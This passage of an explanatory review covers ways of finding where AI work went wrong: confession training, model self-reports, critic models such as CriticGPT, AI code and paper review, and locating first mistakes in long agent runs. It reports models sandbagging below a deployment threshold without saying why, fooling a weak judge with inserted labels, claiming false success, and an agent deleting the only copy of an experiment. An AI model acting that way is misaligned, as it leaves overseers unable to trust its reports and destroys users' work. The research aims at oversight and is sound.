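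Too large an advantage also made the models worse at recognizing correct work. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct functions that the two code models recognized as correct fell from 80% to 45% and from 74% to 52% after training. A reviewer would then see many confessions to faults that don't exist. This side effect was small or absent in the logic puzzles, where a proven "yes" earned its own full reward. Confession training is similar in this respect, because it also rewards an accurate report of compliance.

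### What the tests found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke rule-breaking, reward hacking, made-up facts and scheming. Averaged over these tests, the model failed to comply and then didn't confess in 4.4% of cases.

The 4.4% figure is a share of all cases, not of the failures. A reviewer needs the recall, which is the share of failures that the model confesses, and calculating it from this figure requires knowing how often the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have confessed to about 91% of its failures. If it misbehaved in a fifth of them, it would have confessed to 78%. The tasks also tempted the model to misbehave in its answer, not to lie in its confession, so they are a mild test of honesty under pressure.

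In a more demanding experiment, OpenAI used a judge that the model could fool. The tasks set word counts for each sentence, like the chef's letter, and the same weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with tricks such as adding labels like "(12)", so the judge caught fewer and fewer of the bad answers. But the confessions became more accurate, without the early drop that Bottman and Oblomkov observed, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. This is the best evidence for the argument that honesty is to the model's advantage, because the model could have fooled the judge of its confessions just as easily. However, this was a favourable case for confessions, since anyone can confirm a wrong word count once someone points it out. Some of the improvement may also have come from the cheating, because a deliberate trick is easier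 to admit than an accidental miscount.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer version of the training. Another judge sorted each confession by whether the model admitted that the bad behaviour had broken an objective, mentioned it only elsewhere in the report, was unsure about it, left it out, or denied it. When no bad behaviour had occurred, training changed little, because the model already tended to report none before training. When it had occurred, the main change was that the model more often admitted breaking an objective where it had previously been unsure. That makes the reports more useful to a reviewer, but the training seems to have made the model more thorough rather than stopped it from lying.

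On one test, the model's confessions seemed to get worse after training, with fewer counting as full admissions. The test was for sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose, and the model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. When the researchers read the failures, most were borderline. The model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it did so to stay below the threshold, so it located the error without explaining it. The omission would matter little to a reviewer who only wants to correct the answers, but it would mislead one who wants to know what the model can do, because deliberate mistakes would look like a lack of ability.

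Confessions can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four such traits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. None of the three had OpenAI's confession training, so these rates don't apply to models that did, but they show why any evaluation of confessions should measure precision as well as recall.

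Giving a model a place to report its failures is probably not enough to make it report them. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) prompted a model, without special training, to include a structured self-report in the same output as its answer, and the self-report repeated the prose's account. This is only one case study, and the model wrote the self-report together with the answer, whereas a confession comes after it.

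### Faults the model has not noticed

Almost all the misses in OpenAI's tests came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. The argument about incentives predicts this, since a reward for honesty can encourage a model to present the evidence it has of a deliberate shortcut but can't give it evidence of an error it didn't notice.

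*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes honest reports, which match what the agent believes, from truthful ones, which match the facts. An agent with mistaken beliefs can therefore give an honest report that is false. In the hotel run from the first section, the agent never noticed its currency mistake. Its honest confession would list "give the total in euros" as an objective, mark it as met, and cite the 8,000 euros as evidence, giving the reviewer another reason to trust the wrong figure.

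Confessions should therefore work best on deliberate shortcuts and worst on innocent mistakes, which probably make up most of what reviewers look for in everyday work. Asking a model to check its work doesn't guarantee that it will find such mistakes, as Gemma's trivia answers showed. Still, going through the objectives one at a time may reveal a fault that the model overlooked while writing. The list of uncertainties could also help if the agent had at least wondered about the currency. A later section covers how often agents notice their own first mistake in a long run.

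The report also has a fixed form, so Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer every question honestly and still not reveal what developers didn't think to ask. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, has no fixed form and can contain things developers didn't expect. In a preliminary comparison, a monitoring model that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some cases. Many of those tests concerned subtle influences on an answer, such as a bias, rather than wrongdoing, so they didn't suit confessions well. Confessions have an advantage when there is little reasoning to read, since they remained effective even when the model answered without a chain of thought.

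The finding that misses came from confusion also depends on being able to distinguish confusion from concealment. An innocent omission can look just like a deliberate one, so telling them apart requires tests in which the researchers know what the model knew.

### When training leaves admission to chance

Most training rewards success and ignores whether a model admits failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how such training affects a model that already admits its failures. Their main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on 1,000 examples, 135 of which ended with an honest statement that the search had failed. They then applied 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and repeated this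 20 times with different random choices.

The resulting models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the test puzzles. When they failed, the most candid admitted it 90.3% of the time and the least candid 25.7% of the time. Other models and another puzzle, finding the shortest path through a network, gave similar results:

| Model and task | Retrainings | Failures admitted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
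| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–98.6% | 46.0–61.0% |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77.0% | 15.0–56.1% |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown, with a prompt asking for reports | 8 | 5.6–62.8% | 30.2–61.9% |

The main measure searched for phrases such as "unable to find", so it missed some admissions that were worded differently. In the first row, the broadest alternative measure reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate from 18.5 to 11.3 percentage points, still more than twice the 4.7 points for the solve rate. In the two larger models, ability also varied a lot. A few small tests on other model families, such as Phi and Gemma, didn't show the same wide spread, so the problem isn't universal.

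The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 67.7% before reinforcement learning to 62.8% after it, with ten runs above the starting level and ten below. Training had left admission to chance rather than teaching the models to conceal their failures. Changing only how the computer split each batch of examples, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic, produced admission rates from 18.6% to 84.8%. Ten continuations from one saved state, halfway through training, ended between 11.2% and 88.0%, the widest range in eight such tests.

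Admission also consists of several stages. The model has to check its answer, use the evidence that it is wrong, reach a point where a report could begin, begin the report, and finish the admission. In Countdown, the models nearly always reached such a point, with a median probability of 95.2%, but then differed widely in whether they admitted failure. Stopping them there and inserting a paragraph break, which came just before failure reports in the training examples, raised average admission from 71% to 83% and cut the spread between runs by more than half. Telling the model that its answer was wrong had no consistent further effect, but supplying the first two words of an admission helped much more. In other puzzles and formats, a different stage was the weak one.

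These results may explain why confessions could succeed where ordinary answers don't. The Countdown models faltered at admitting failure unprompted, and a request for a report removes the need to do that. The request can't guarantee that the model checks its answer first, and OpenAI's misses from confusion would arise at that earlier stage. This connection is a conjecture, because when a Countdown model didn't report an error, we can't tell whether it had failed to notice the error or had noticed it and not reported it.

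Feng and colleagues found a partial remedy called reference anchoring. It penalizes the model during reinforcement learning for drifting from its starting behaviour, but only on failed answers in the correct format. For the 1.5B model on Countdown, this cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points. Part of that drop came from slower learning, since an unanchored model at the same level of skill had a standard deviation of 13.9. The average admission rate stayed about the same, and the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. On shortest paths, the solve rate fell by about 8 points.

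The 7B model did better. Its average admission rate rose from 52% to 84%, and its solve rate rose by 6.9 points. Silent failures fell from 21% to 2%, but false claims of success fell only from 27% to 14%. False claims are worse for a reviewer than silence because they draw attention away from the fault. Anchoring also preserves only behavior the model had at the start. It can preserve a model's habit of reporting that it found no solution, but that report doesn't locate a wrong step.

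The study is compatible with OpenAI's results, because confession training rewards admission and the study's main experiments didn't. If anything, the study gives a reason to reward admission. Feng and colleagues taught models to write "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it, and its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to write it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A reward for honest reports should similarly make them more consistent, but it has to start before the reports disappear. In the coding experiments, a direct reward could strengthen failure reports that the model still sometimes produced, but it couldn't bring back reports that had disappeared, because there was nothing left to reward.

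Whether confessions are stable remains open. Testing this would require training several times with the same confession reward and measuring recall each time. No results from such a test seem to be public yet. OpenAI described its experiments as limited in scale, and in January 2026 Barak and colleagues said larger ones were still planned. Without such results, a good confession rate in one model is weak evidence about the next version, particularly if later training drops the reward.

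## Can a critic model point reviewers to the flaws?

A confession covers only the faults that a model detected in its own work. A critic is a model that searches an answer for flaws and comments on them, whether the answer came from a person, another model or the critic itself. It can point to a passage and explain what is wrong with it, and it can also report omissions.

### Early evidence from summaries

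In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws. They trained a language model to imitate human-written critiques. Participants then read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could. For each summary, one participant worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques from the model. Participants who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content.

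People who see a list of complaints may accept bad ones, so a higher count doesn't prove that they found more real flaws. To check this, the researchers had writers hide a flaw in some summaries and later judge the participants' critiques. Participants found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the critiques valid with help and 73% without, so help hardly lowered precision. But participants wrote more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones per summary rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

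### Recognizing a bad answer without naming the flaw

A model may recognize that an answer is bad without being able to put the flaw into words, which leaves the search to the reviewer. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by taking two answers to the same question and choosing between them in two ways:

- **By recognition:** the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower probability wins.
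- **By critique:** the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

Over many questions, the gap is

gap = quality of answers chosen by recognition − quality of answers chosen by critique.

If accuracy at picking the better answer were 70% with recognition and 62% with critiques, the gap would be 8 percentage points. A positive gap suggests that the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

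The gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. On summaries, larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap stayed about the same size. That is discouraging for error localization because it suggests that a more capable model's critiques won't automatically show reviewers every flaw it can detect.

However, the gap is an imperfect measure of hidden knowledge. A model might recognize a careless writer's style and rate the summary poorly without having found any flaw in it, so it would have no location to report. In the critique method, a person discards invalid complaints, so a model can do well by guessing. A critique can also count as valid without quoting the faulty passage.

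A year later, *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin et al., 2023) found that only large models judged answers clearly better than chance, and that models had particular trouble judging their own answers. Building a good critic seemed to require both a capable model and special training.

### How CriticGPT learned to comment

The model from 2022 imitated human critiques, so it was unlikely to find flaws that no human would have written down. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead trained a critic on ratings of its own critiques. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reviewed short programs. It marked each error by quoting the passage where it occurred, then explained the error in a comment after the quote.

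In one example, a function was supposed to open files only in the folder "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", but a path into a folder called "/safedir2" also begins that way. CriticGPT flagged this check, mentioned the risk from folders with similar names, and suggested a safer method. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, though nobody had asked for more than that. A reviewer would have had to separate the serious comment from the trivial one.

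The training worked as follows:

1. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that a model had written. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, which led them to plant harder bugs.
2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one based on their own description. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique included the planted bug, missed other serious problems, raised trivial points or invented problems. They also gave an overall rating.
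3. A separate model, the reward model, learned to predict the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Planted bugs are errors inserted on purpose, so their location is known. Without a known bug, raters had trouble checking obscure claims or noticing what a critique had missed, and they often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained only on programs without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. But the bugs people plant differ from the ones models produce, and after reinforcement learning, CriticGPT tended not to mention kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

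### Choosing between a short and a long critique

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. Reinforcement learning alone had given CriticGPT high precision but lower recall, so the researchers added a search that could produce longer critiques.

The search forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage. It generates four possible continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces each to quote another passage. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, four from the first round and eight from each of the others. It picks the one with the highest value of

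rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights,

where rm_score is the reward model's score, num_highlights is the number of quoted passages, and LENGTH_MODIFIER is a bonus for each passage.

Take an invented program with three bugs. A short critique has two highlights, both on real bugs, and a reward score of 1.0. A long one has five highlights, which cover all three bugs and two problems that don't exist, and a reward score of 0.4. The choice depends on the bonus:

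| Bonus per highlight | Short critique | Long critique | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Short: precision 100%, recall 67% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | Long: precision 60%, recall 100% |

At a bonus of 0.2, both critiques score 1.4. Developers can change the balance without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged two to five highlights, and used the one that averaged four for their main results. They didn't know which balance would be best for the people who rate answers for training, because testing this would have required a separate set of ratings for each setting.

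### What CriticGPT achieved

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring errors, and they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. The reviewers could run the code, but they wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. A critic trained on planted bugs would be expected to have a larger advantage on them, so the 63% figure is the better guide to ordinary use. That figure measures preference rather than recall, because raters also considered style and length.

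Other reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of unaided people. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added any, so they mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments rather than finding flaws it had missed.

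CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. This headline comparison needs care, because the 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT reported a problem. If it reported problems in a quarter of the answers, it would have exposed serious flaws in 6% of them overall, no more than a second rater found without critiques. It would still have saved work, because people would have had to reread only that quarter.

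The researchers also trained a classifier to recognize programs with planted bugs. In the tenth of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Writing a critique can therefore reveal errors that a simple verdict misses, so recognizing flaws doesn't always work better than naming them.

On hard competition problems, however, an early critic didn't help significantly. People had 20 minutes to say which of two programs was correct, without running either. The researchers suspect the critic fell short because they had generated many programs to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique.

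### Code review since 2024

CriticGPT reviewed short programs in isolation, but real software has many files that depend on one another. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI put into everyday use, which can search the whole code base and run code. In the paper's tests, this access helped a model catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms.

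They still put precision first, because developers stop using a noisy tool. A comment is worth making if its expected value is positive:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm > 0.

Here C_saved is the loss that a correct comment avoids, and the other two terms are the time spent checking the comment and the extra damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does additional damage, through lost trust, equivalent to 10 minutes. For a bug that would waste an hour, the comment is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. For a style problem that would waste six minutes, it needs about a 94% chance. CriticGPT's search gave every highlight the same bonus, so only the reward model's score could account for importance.

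Figures from everyday use are encouraging but hard to interpret. At OpenAI, code authors made changes after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which probably understates its precision because authors may ignore a correct comment about a minor problem. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, which probably understates false alarms because an engineer who disagrees with a finding may not bother to mark it. The share of Anthropic's proposed code changes that received substantive comments also rose from 16% to 54% (InfoQ, 2026).

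Better evidence on recall comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. Agents reviewed each change and ranked their findings by severity. They had access to the project but weren't told that the change contained a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, had the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. Five months earlier, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 47.7%.

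These bugs arose naturally, so the main objection to tests with planted bugs doesn't apply. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was accepted, and 64.2% of those that surfaced only afterwards. The second figure matters more to a reviewer who wants help, because human reviewers had let those bugs through. But the test measures only recall, so if an agent lists five findings and one matches the known bug, the score doesn't depend on whether the other four are correct.

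*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had models judge whether short programs did what their descriptions required. The models often rejected correct programs, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. One possible reason is that asking a model to explain the flaws implies that there are some. A developer who wants more thorough comments should therefore also test the critic separately for false alarms on correct code.

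### What 45 scientists found in AI reviews

Scientific papers are a harder test in one respect, because nobody can run a paper to see whether its argument works. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' official reviewers and from agents based on three models. The agents could read supplementary files and code, and raise at most five points per paper.

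| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | False or unclear criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 7.7% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 20.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 13.8% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 18.1% | 50.2% |

A correct criticism can still be trivial. Combining the study's figures for the three models gives a rough breakdown. Of every 100 AI criticisms, about 16 were false or unclear, 8 were correct but not worth including, and 24 were correct but minor, such as typos or style issues. A little over half were correct and significant.

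The best AI reviewer therefore made more false criticisms than the top-rated human but also a larger share of fully useful ones. The five-point limit may have contributed, since an agent could leave out its weaker points, while human reviews averaged about nine points. Correctness was also hard to judge. Two scientists rating the same criticism disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct.

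The scientists' written comments explain some of the failures. Their most common complaint was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. In 37 of 260 comments on weaknesses, they objected that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticized a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. A false claim of this kind takes a lot of work to refute, because the person checking it may have to read the whole paper and its supplements.

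### More comments, more faults?

The trade-off from CriticGPT's search is still there, but it now varies a great deal between systems. Kim and colleagues built a test in which precision is the share of an AI's criticisms that are correct, significant and well supported, and recall is the share of such human criticisms that the AI also raises. An AI judge scored the results:

| System | Criticisms per paper | Precision | Recall |
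|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at most 5 | 3.6 | 94% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, at most 15 | 7.4 | 95% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, at most 5 | 4.7 | 71% | 39% |
| OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.7, no such limit | 18.6 | 58% | 41% |

Raising the limit on GPT-5.4's comments increased recall without lowering precision, so the stricter limit had only suppressed good comments. OpenAIReview, another review tool, made four times as many criticisms as the limited Claude agent but had almost the same recall and lower precision. A developer therefore can't assume that more criticisms will identify more faults, or that a limit won't exclude valid ones.

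Splitting a review into stages can also raise recall. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main review round of a large AI conference. Separate stages checked aspects of each paper, such as the experiments and the mathematics, before a final stage revised the review. In a test with 783 planted flaws, the system found 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on technical correctness, at 76%, and worst on flaws in a paper's significance, at 45%. The stage that specialized in significance had found 53%, so combining and revising the findings lost some real flaws.

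Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated the AI reviews 0.67 points above human ones for finding technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. People chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from the AI, so both results could reflect their attitudes to AI.

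*FLAWS* (2025) was a stricter test of location. It planted errors that undermined a paper's main claims and required models to identify the faulty text. GPT-5, the best model tested, succeeded in 39.1% of 713 cases, even with ten guesses. That is lower than the 64% in the conference test, but the two tests used different errors and models, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder it is to locate a flaw than to mention it.

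### The right place with the wrong fault

A critic can point a reviewer to the right passage but misidentify the flaw in it. Kim and colleagues compared AI and human criticisms by which part of the paper they addressed and by what they said about it. The three AI reviewers together addressed the same part as 83.0% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46.3% of cases. Some of these differences were harmless, since one figure can have two separate flaws.

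The mismatch is clearer with known security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight models on 265 code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into systems such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. If that share also holds for the best model, it pointed to a correct file in about 93% of cases.

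Whether such a near miss helps depends on how the reviewer uses it. A reviewer who finds that the stated problem doesn't exist may dismiss the comment and move on, but one who inspects the nearby code anyway may find the real flaw, even in a file with thousands of lines. A tool could therefore give separate confidence estimates for the location and the explanation.

A precise pointer also doesn't prove that the model examined what it points to. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score how clearly reviews referred to specific parts of a paper. Human reviews averaged 3.75 out of 5 and GPT-5.2's averaged 4.67. But every model they tested made some comments about figures, although the researchers had given it only the text. Such comments were rare, at fewer than one per 20 papers.

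Adding a second AI critic protects less against missed flaws than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that when they paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers of a paper, 20.9% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Some of this agreement reflects real and obvious flaws, but the AI reviewers may also miss the same flaws. Critics can also check each other's comments or argue against each other, but these are separate methods with their own problems.

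### Faults spread over many places

McAleese and colleagues warned that a bug can extend over many lines and be hard to localize, and they didn't test such cases. A comment on a single quote works for a fault in one line, but less well for a conflict between two parts of the code. If one file stores prices in cents and another reads them as euros, each file may look correct on its own.

Newer critics can at least express such conflicts. The AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study could support one criticism with several quotes from a paper, its code and outside sources. When reviewing a physics paper, GPT-5.2 flagged that the main text and the algorithm described a central formula differently, and used the released code to show why the difference mattered. No other reviewer had checked this. One of the scientists said that reading the code would normally take too much time.

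These faults are still hard to find. Yang and colleagues found that agents were less likely to catch bugs in large or varied changes, and bugs that required reasoning across distant parts of a project. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on proprietary code from a large company, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project. Agents also sometimes trusted a misleading description of the change. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found similar trouble when the evidence for a defect was spread over several rounds of discussion and revision.

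Agents do better with more effort, but how they spend it matters. Yang and colleagues found that prompting agents to explore the project further improved performance by up to 5.8% and raised costs by 10%. Using several agents improved performance by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. Even the best agent ran code in only 9.7% of its turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching, so it often relied on what the code appeared to do.

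## Can a model find the step where a long agent run went wrong?

A critic comments on finished work, but the reviewer of a long agent run also needs to know where in the record the run first went wrong. That point may be far from anything that looks wrong in the result.

Researchers first studied how well models find the wrong step in short mathematical reasoning. ProcessBench (2025) is a collection of step-by-step solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error. A model has to name that step or report that the solution is correct. Rahman and colleagues use the same format for agents, but agent runs are harder to check. A person can judge a line of algebra mostly from what is on the page, but to judge an agent's action they need to know what a website, file or test had just shown it. The agent may also repair a mistake 20 steps after making it.

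### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Who&When collection, had models search the logs of failed runs in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and identifies the agent and the step at fault. In the step-by-step method, it checks one step at a time for a mistake and stops at the first step it flags. In the halving method, it predicts which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

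Halving seems efficient, because a log of 128 steps needs only seven decisions. But a single wrong decision discards the half that contains the mistake, and no later decision can bring it back. If each decision is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven are right with a probability of

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

To find the right step 90% of the time, the model would need to get each decision right 98.5% of the time. The early decisions are probably the hardest, since they involve the most text.

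Reading step by step has a similar weakness. Suppose the mistake is at step 20 and the model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps. The chance that it reaches step 20 without a false alarm is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, and it still has to recognize the mistake there.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. The table averages its results over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the task:

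| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, therefore come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped the judge identify the responsible agent, but the judge then found the step less often than random guessing would. Guessing does fairly well only because most of the logs have ten steps or fewer. On the long logs, the best result for the step was 8.8%, compared with 4.2% for guessing. All three methods fell to nearly zero on logs of more than about 90 steps.

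The judge found the right step more often when it combined two methods, first naming an agent from the whole log and then searching only that agent's steps. This worked in 12.3% of the long logs, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone, but used 70% more text. Across the long logs as a whole, each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer choosing which part of a system to improve could therefore benefit from hints that are too unreliable for a reviewer of a single run.

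### How long runs go wrong

Rahman and colleagues studied long runs in more detail. Their 2,518 runs cover software engineering, computer use in a terminal, and biological data analysis, and 1,423 of them form a benchmark called Traverse. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, a third settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. Following the rule for first mistakes from the first section, the annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at the time. They judged the agent's thoughts and actions but not the environment's responses.

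Agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged the error, and in 72.6% the agent kept acting without correcting it. When agents did notice a mistake, an error message had usually alerted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. AI judges decided whether an agent had noticed, and Rahman and colleagues call the findings on noticing and recovery directional because the samples were smaller.

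Noticing a mistake didn't seem to help much either. Within each kind of task, agents recovered at almost the same rate whether or not they had noticed their mistake. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the environment. A failing test makes a software agent change its code even if the agent never connects the failure to its earlier decision, and a passing test confirms the repair. So a reviewer who reads "I made a mistake earlier" in a log shouldn't assume that the problem is solved.

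Mistakes also came in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software runs and 5.3% in computer-use runs. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as errors spreading, which is plausible because later steps build on earlier ones. But differences in task difficulty could also explain some of the jump, since a wrong step is more likely to come from a hard task, where the next step is also more likely to be wrong. The AI judges' assessments of each mistake are better evidence for spreading. They classed 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new, but only 39% in the last third, and attributed the rest to earlier mistakes.

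The most visible mistakes often come after a run has already gone wrong. Faulty actions, such as rejected commands and repeated attempts, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while faults in reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. A reviewer who scans a log for error messages will therefore find many consequences of earlier mistakes but miss many of the mistakes that caused them. Working backward from the end is no easier, because 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs end on a step that looks correct.

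Looking for the first mistake can also miss serious harm. One agent ran out of disk space and made room by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the run still counted as solved. A safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, and annotators had labelled 54% of those actions as correct steps. Another AI judge disagreed about many of these cases, so the number of harmful actions is uncertain. Still, a reviewer who cares about irreversible damage needs to search for it separately.

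### Detecting a failure and locating it

Rahman and colleagues then had six leading models of early 2026 read each run and name the first mistake or report that there was none. Each answer shows both whether the model flagged the run and where it placed the error, so detecting and locating can be compared directly. The table below gives the results for software runs. Its third and fifth columns are calculated from the published figures for precision, recall and exact match.

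| Judge | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | First mistake found | Found, as a share of flagged failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 26.8% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 21.9% | 27% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 74% | 54% | 19.1% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 39% | 17.9% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 12.1% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 7.2% | 23% |

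The last column is the fairest measure of the gap. When a judge rightly flagged a failed run, it pointed to the first mistake in only 19% to 38% of cases. On computer-use runs, the best judge, GPT-5.5, found the first mistake in 32.3% of all failed runs, and the judges found it in 27% to 34% of the failures they flagged. The judges did much better on the science runs, where the best reached 63.2%, but those runs averaged only about ten steps and 38 of them had failed.

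GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had opposite biases on software runs. GPT-5.5 caught most failures but also flagged more than half of the correct runs, which would waste a reviewer's time. Opus raised far fewer false alarms but missed two thirds of the failures, which largely explains its poor score for locating errors. When it did flag a failed run, it located the error about as well as most of the other models.

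These biases also depended on the task. On computer-use runs, Opus flagged 92% of the failures and about half of the correct runs, while GPT-5.5 flagged 98% of the failures and about 80% of the correct runs. F1 scores for detection reached 88.2% on these runs, but three quarters of the runs had failed, so flagging every run would have scored about 86%. Judges detect failures far more often than they locate them, but they don't reliably tell failed runs from correct ones.

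A hint can still help if it is close to the mistake. GPT-5.5's hint was within three steps of the first mistake in 48.7% of failed software runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 45.8%. These runs averaged 28 steps, so a reviewer who checked three steps on either side of the hint would read about a quarter of the run and find the first mistake roughly half the time.

The prompt's wording may have lowered the judges' scores somewhat. It defined an error as something that must contribute directly to the wrong outcome, but the labels mark the earliest wrong step. A judge that followed the prompt closely might skip an early mistake that the agent later corrected.

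### Training a small model to find errors

Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, to judge every step of a run. It has about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, so it is much smaller and cheaper to run than the leading models. The training had two stages:

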